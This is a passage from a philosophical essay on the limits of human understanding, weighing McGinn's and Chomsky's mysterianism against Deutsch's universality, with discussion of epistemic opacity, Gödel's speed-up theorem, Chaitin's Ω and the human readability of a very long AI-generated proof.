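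McGinn's conclusion conflicts with Deutsch's. McGinn writes that even descendants with much larger frontal lobes would be stumped if they formed their concepts the way we do. A mind that formed them differently might find the problem easy. In *Too hard for our kind of mind* (London Review of Books), Jerry Fodor sums up McGinn's view as saying that we are either not smart enough or smart in the wrong way, and adds that these may amount to the same thing. Deutsch's view implies that they are different, because extra hardware would fix only the first.

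The weak point is the claim that perception and introspection are the only two routes. McGinn notes that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from either, so people apparently have a third way of forming concepts. He would have to show that this third way can't reach the missing property either. Demircioğlu argues in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* that McGinn's reasons for thinking the solution is out of reach conflict with his claim that a natural solution exists. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, considers closure an intuition rather than an argument, and thinks it fits intellectual history badly. McGinn gives an example of this when he concedes that the philosopher John Locke now looks wrong for thinking the true science of matter was forever beyond us.

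Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he regards the existence of mysteries as a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that enable an embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he sees no reason for minds to be different. Rats, for instance, cannot learn a maze that depends on prime numbers, such as one with the correct turns at junctions 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, however long they are trained. A mystery to rats may be a simple problem for people, and a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries just as simple.

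Such comparisons show that some minds are closed to some concepts. Sotala notes that Bostrom illustrates quality superintelligence with similar evidence, since animals do not acquire human abilities even when humans train them intensively. But no other animal writes things down or invents notation for ideas it could not previously hold. Chomsky's own example of navigation supports this reply. People lack the cognitive abilities that ants and bees use to navigate, yet he accepts that we can sometimes match them with instruments. However, a participant in DragonGod's discussion asked which part of the case for human universality a chimpanzee could not have made while looking at an ant.

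Chomsky also responds to Deutsch's claim that the search for better explanations can continue without end. He replies that something infinite can still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences but doesn't include Greek, and the infinite set of whole numbers doesn't include all the real numbers, such as √2. The logic is sound, but the examples also support Deutsch, because English speakers can learn Greek and mathematicians have constructed the real numbers from whole numbers. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) goes further and asks whether all human mathematics is deeply limited because people formulate it in human language. If so, every extension of the number system so far has taken place within that limit, and the success of those extensions is not evidence against it.

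### Computations that nobody can survey

People can also lose track of a process in which every step is easy. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if that person does not know every element of it that matters for knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. If a weather simulation performs 10^18 additions and multiplications, someone who checked one per second without sleeping would need about 32 billion years to check them all.

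This differs from McGinn's closure because no concept is missing, and a schoolchild could do any one of the steps. Deutsch thinks tools can remove this kind of obstacle, and another computer can repeat the calculation and compare the results. But a person who reads "no errors found" still hasn't surveyed the steps.

Opacity can also come in degrees, as San Pedro (2020) argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. This fits the work of forecasters, who know the equations for air and heat and can often explain why the simulated storm formed without having checked every multiplication. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers Humphreys' definition too narrow, since a process can be hard to understand for reasons other than having too many steps to check. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning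 does not come from the person's limitations, which would mean that a cleverer person would face it too.

### Proofs that must be long and facts without reasons

Two results in mathematical logic do not prove that some knowledge is out of human reach, though they seem to at first. The first, Kurt Gödel's 1936 speed-up theorem, shows that stronger axioms can make some proofs vastly shorter.

The sentence "This sentence has no proof from these axioms with fewer than 10^100 symbols" can refer to a standard set of axioms for arithmetic. If it had a proof that short, it would be false, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms prove only truths, the sentence is true and has no proof that short. It can still be proved by going through every possible proof below that length and confirming that none of them works, but that proof needs at least 10^100 symbols, far more than there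 are atoms in the observable universe. If we add an axiom that the original axioms never lead to a contradiction, a careful version of the reasoning in this paragraph becomes a proof that a person can read.

Gödel showed that no computable formula limits how much a change of axioms can shorten a proof. So a hopelessly long proof may only mean that people are using the wrong axioms, and they can adopt better ones. A computer restricted to the original axioms would also need 10^100 symbols. Changing axioms can't permanently solve the problem for either people or computers, because every consistent system strong enough for arithmetic has short theorems whose shortest proofs are enormous.

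The second result comes from Gregory Chaitin, who measures the information in a string of bits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million repetitions of "01". But most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far more strings than short programs. There are 2^n strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program.

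Chaitin found mathematical facts with the same property. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, in a language where a program's own bits determine where it ends, the probability that the program eventually stops running is a definite number, called Ω. Each binary digit of Ω is therefore a fixed 0 or 1. But a set of axioms containing n bits of information can settle only about n of those digits. Proving a thousand more would require about a thousand more bits of axioms, which is little better than assuming the answer.

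Such facts have no explanation shorter than themselves. Neither a person nor a superintelligence can understand why the next digit is a 1, because there is no reason. These digits are therefore poor examples of knowledge beyond any human, because such knowledge would have to be something that another mind understands and people can't.

### Does following every step amount to understanding?

People can follow a computation without understanding it, which makes premise 5 of Deutsch's argument harder to accept. Suppose two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. Someone could check a computer's list of millions of failed attempts, find it complete, and know that the task is impossible without knowing why. The short explanation is that each domino covers one white and one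 black square, but the missing corners have the same colour. Someone who understands this can also say that the obstacle disappears if the missing corners have different colours, which they could not learn from the list.

A participant in the thread on Deutsch makes the same point with the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. With unlimited paper and time, he could compute one of its huge values and still have no sense of what it meant. Another participant says Einstein's pencil helped because the important points ended up in his head, where he could reason with them. Research on expertise supports this. Sotala describes experts as having developed the right mental representations to recognize a situation and what matters in it, whereas novices reason step by step and often still do badly.

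DragonGod's discussion contains a good reply on Deutsch's behalf. People can pack a complicated structure into a single concept that takes up little memory, then build further structures out of such concepts. The colouring argument does this for the millions of failed attempts. Understanding a whole would then require no more working memory than understanding a part, as long as suitable concepts exist and people can form them. Chaitin's theorem shows that such concepts don't always exist, and McGinn and Chomsky ask whether people can form the ones that do.

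We can use the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to estimate roughly how far a reader could get with time alone. Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages isn't absurd as a measure of length, since his 17 million lines of code would fill about 425,000 pages at 40 lines per page. The table uses three guesses at reading speed and assumes 250 working days a year.

| Reading speed | 250,000 pages | The 1,155-page account |
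|---|---|---|
| 240 pages a day, like a novel | about 4 years | about 5 days |
| 10 pages a day, following the argument | 100 years | about 5 months |
| 1 page a day, for very hard material | 1,000 years | nearly 5 years |

Someone who read ten pages a day throughout a 40-year career would finish 40% of the long version and would probably have forgotten the beginning. At the same pace, the 1,155-page account would take about four months. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, predicted that mathematicians working together could shorten the proof to under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. The 1,155-page account is already close to his lower figure.

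A hundred people could read the 250,000 pages in a year if each took 2,500, but each would then know only 1% of the argument. If any person's section could depend on any other's, there would be 4,950 pairs of sections whose connections somebody had to understand. Mathematicians already have trouble sharing work like this. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, specialists in one field can often barely follow even the summary of a paper in another. In 2020, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked people who formalize mathematics for computers to check one of his proofs, because nobody else knew the area well enough. Six months later they had confirmed it.

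Summaries can connect the sections. Suppose someone condenses every ten pages into one, and repeats this until 250,000 pages have become 25. A reader could finish those 25 pages in two and a half days. To trace the support for one claim, the reader would then read ten pages at each of the four levels below, or about 65 pages including the top level. One person could grasp the plan and examine any part that seemed doubtful, even though nobody would have read everything.

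This works only if the argument has a plan to extract. A list of the digits of Ω has none, so it would fail in the first round. So far, AI proofs seem to condense well. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University summarized the argument of a 49-page AI paper on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in half a page. Half a page is enough partly because the reader is a number theorist with years of training. A summary also tends to leave out what Terence Tao calls a proof's "penumbra", the surrounding knowledge of which approaches fail and which steps matter.

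The remaining kind of help is human enhancement. Deutsch expects the technology that makes AI faster to also speed up human thought, and he argues that an artificial device could do the job of any specialized part of the brain that someone lacks. A participant in the thread on Deutsch accepts that he might come to understand anything if better hardware gradually became part of his mind. But he thinks his future self might be unable to explain it to his present self. He compares this to explaining the mathematics of semiconductors to himself in kindergarten, which he couldn't usefully do even though a child that age can learn to carry out the basic logical operations.

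### Disagreements about a word and about minds

Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone agreed about what people can do, as the history of gravity shows. For Isaac Newton and his contemporaries, understanding a force meant having a mechanical model in which bodies push one another. Newton's law predicted the motions of the planets without such a model, and he called the idea of bodies acting on each other across empty space an absurdity. Chomsky's earlier essay *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009) argues that scientists then quietly lowered their aim, from making the world intelligible to making theories of it intelligible. Nobody disputes what teenagers learn to calculate about gravity at school. They understand it by the new standard, but by the old one Locke was right and it is still a mystery.

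The same sort of dispute arises over whether a team of a hundred readers understands a proof that none of its members does, and over whether an enhanced person still counts as human. Much of Deutsch's conclusion depends on the second question. If brain implants count as tools, very little may be beyond any human. Otherwise, his argument for premise 4 has to rely on paper, computers and other people, which extend memory much better than they extend the number of ideas someone can consider at once.

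Whether people can form every concept that another mind could use, and whether universality arrives all at once or in degrees, are both questions about minds. Chomsky thinks that experiments could help to find the boundary between problems and mysteries, but evidence for an absolute limit would be hard to collect, since another century of teaching might always succeed where the last one failed. The strongest evidence would be a short body of knowledge that AI systems could quickly teach one another, that gave reliably correct answers to new questions, and that no human could learn to use despite decades of good teaching. Length could not explain such a failure, so the likely explanation would be a concept that people lack. In the best-studied attempt at teaching so far, by contrast, the four grandmasters improved after seeing a handful of AlphaZero's moves.
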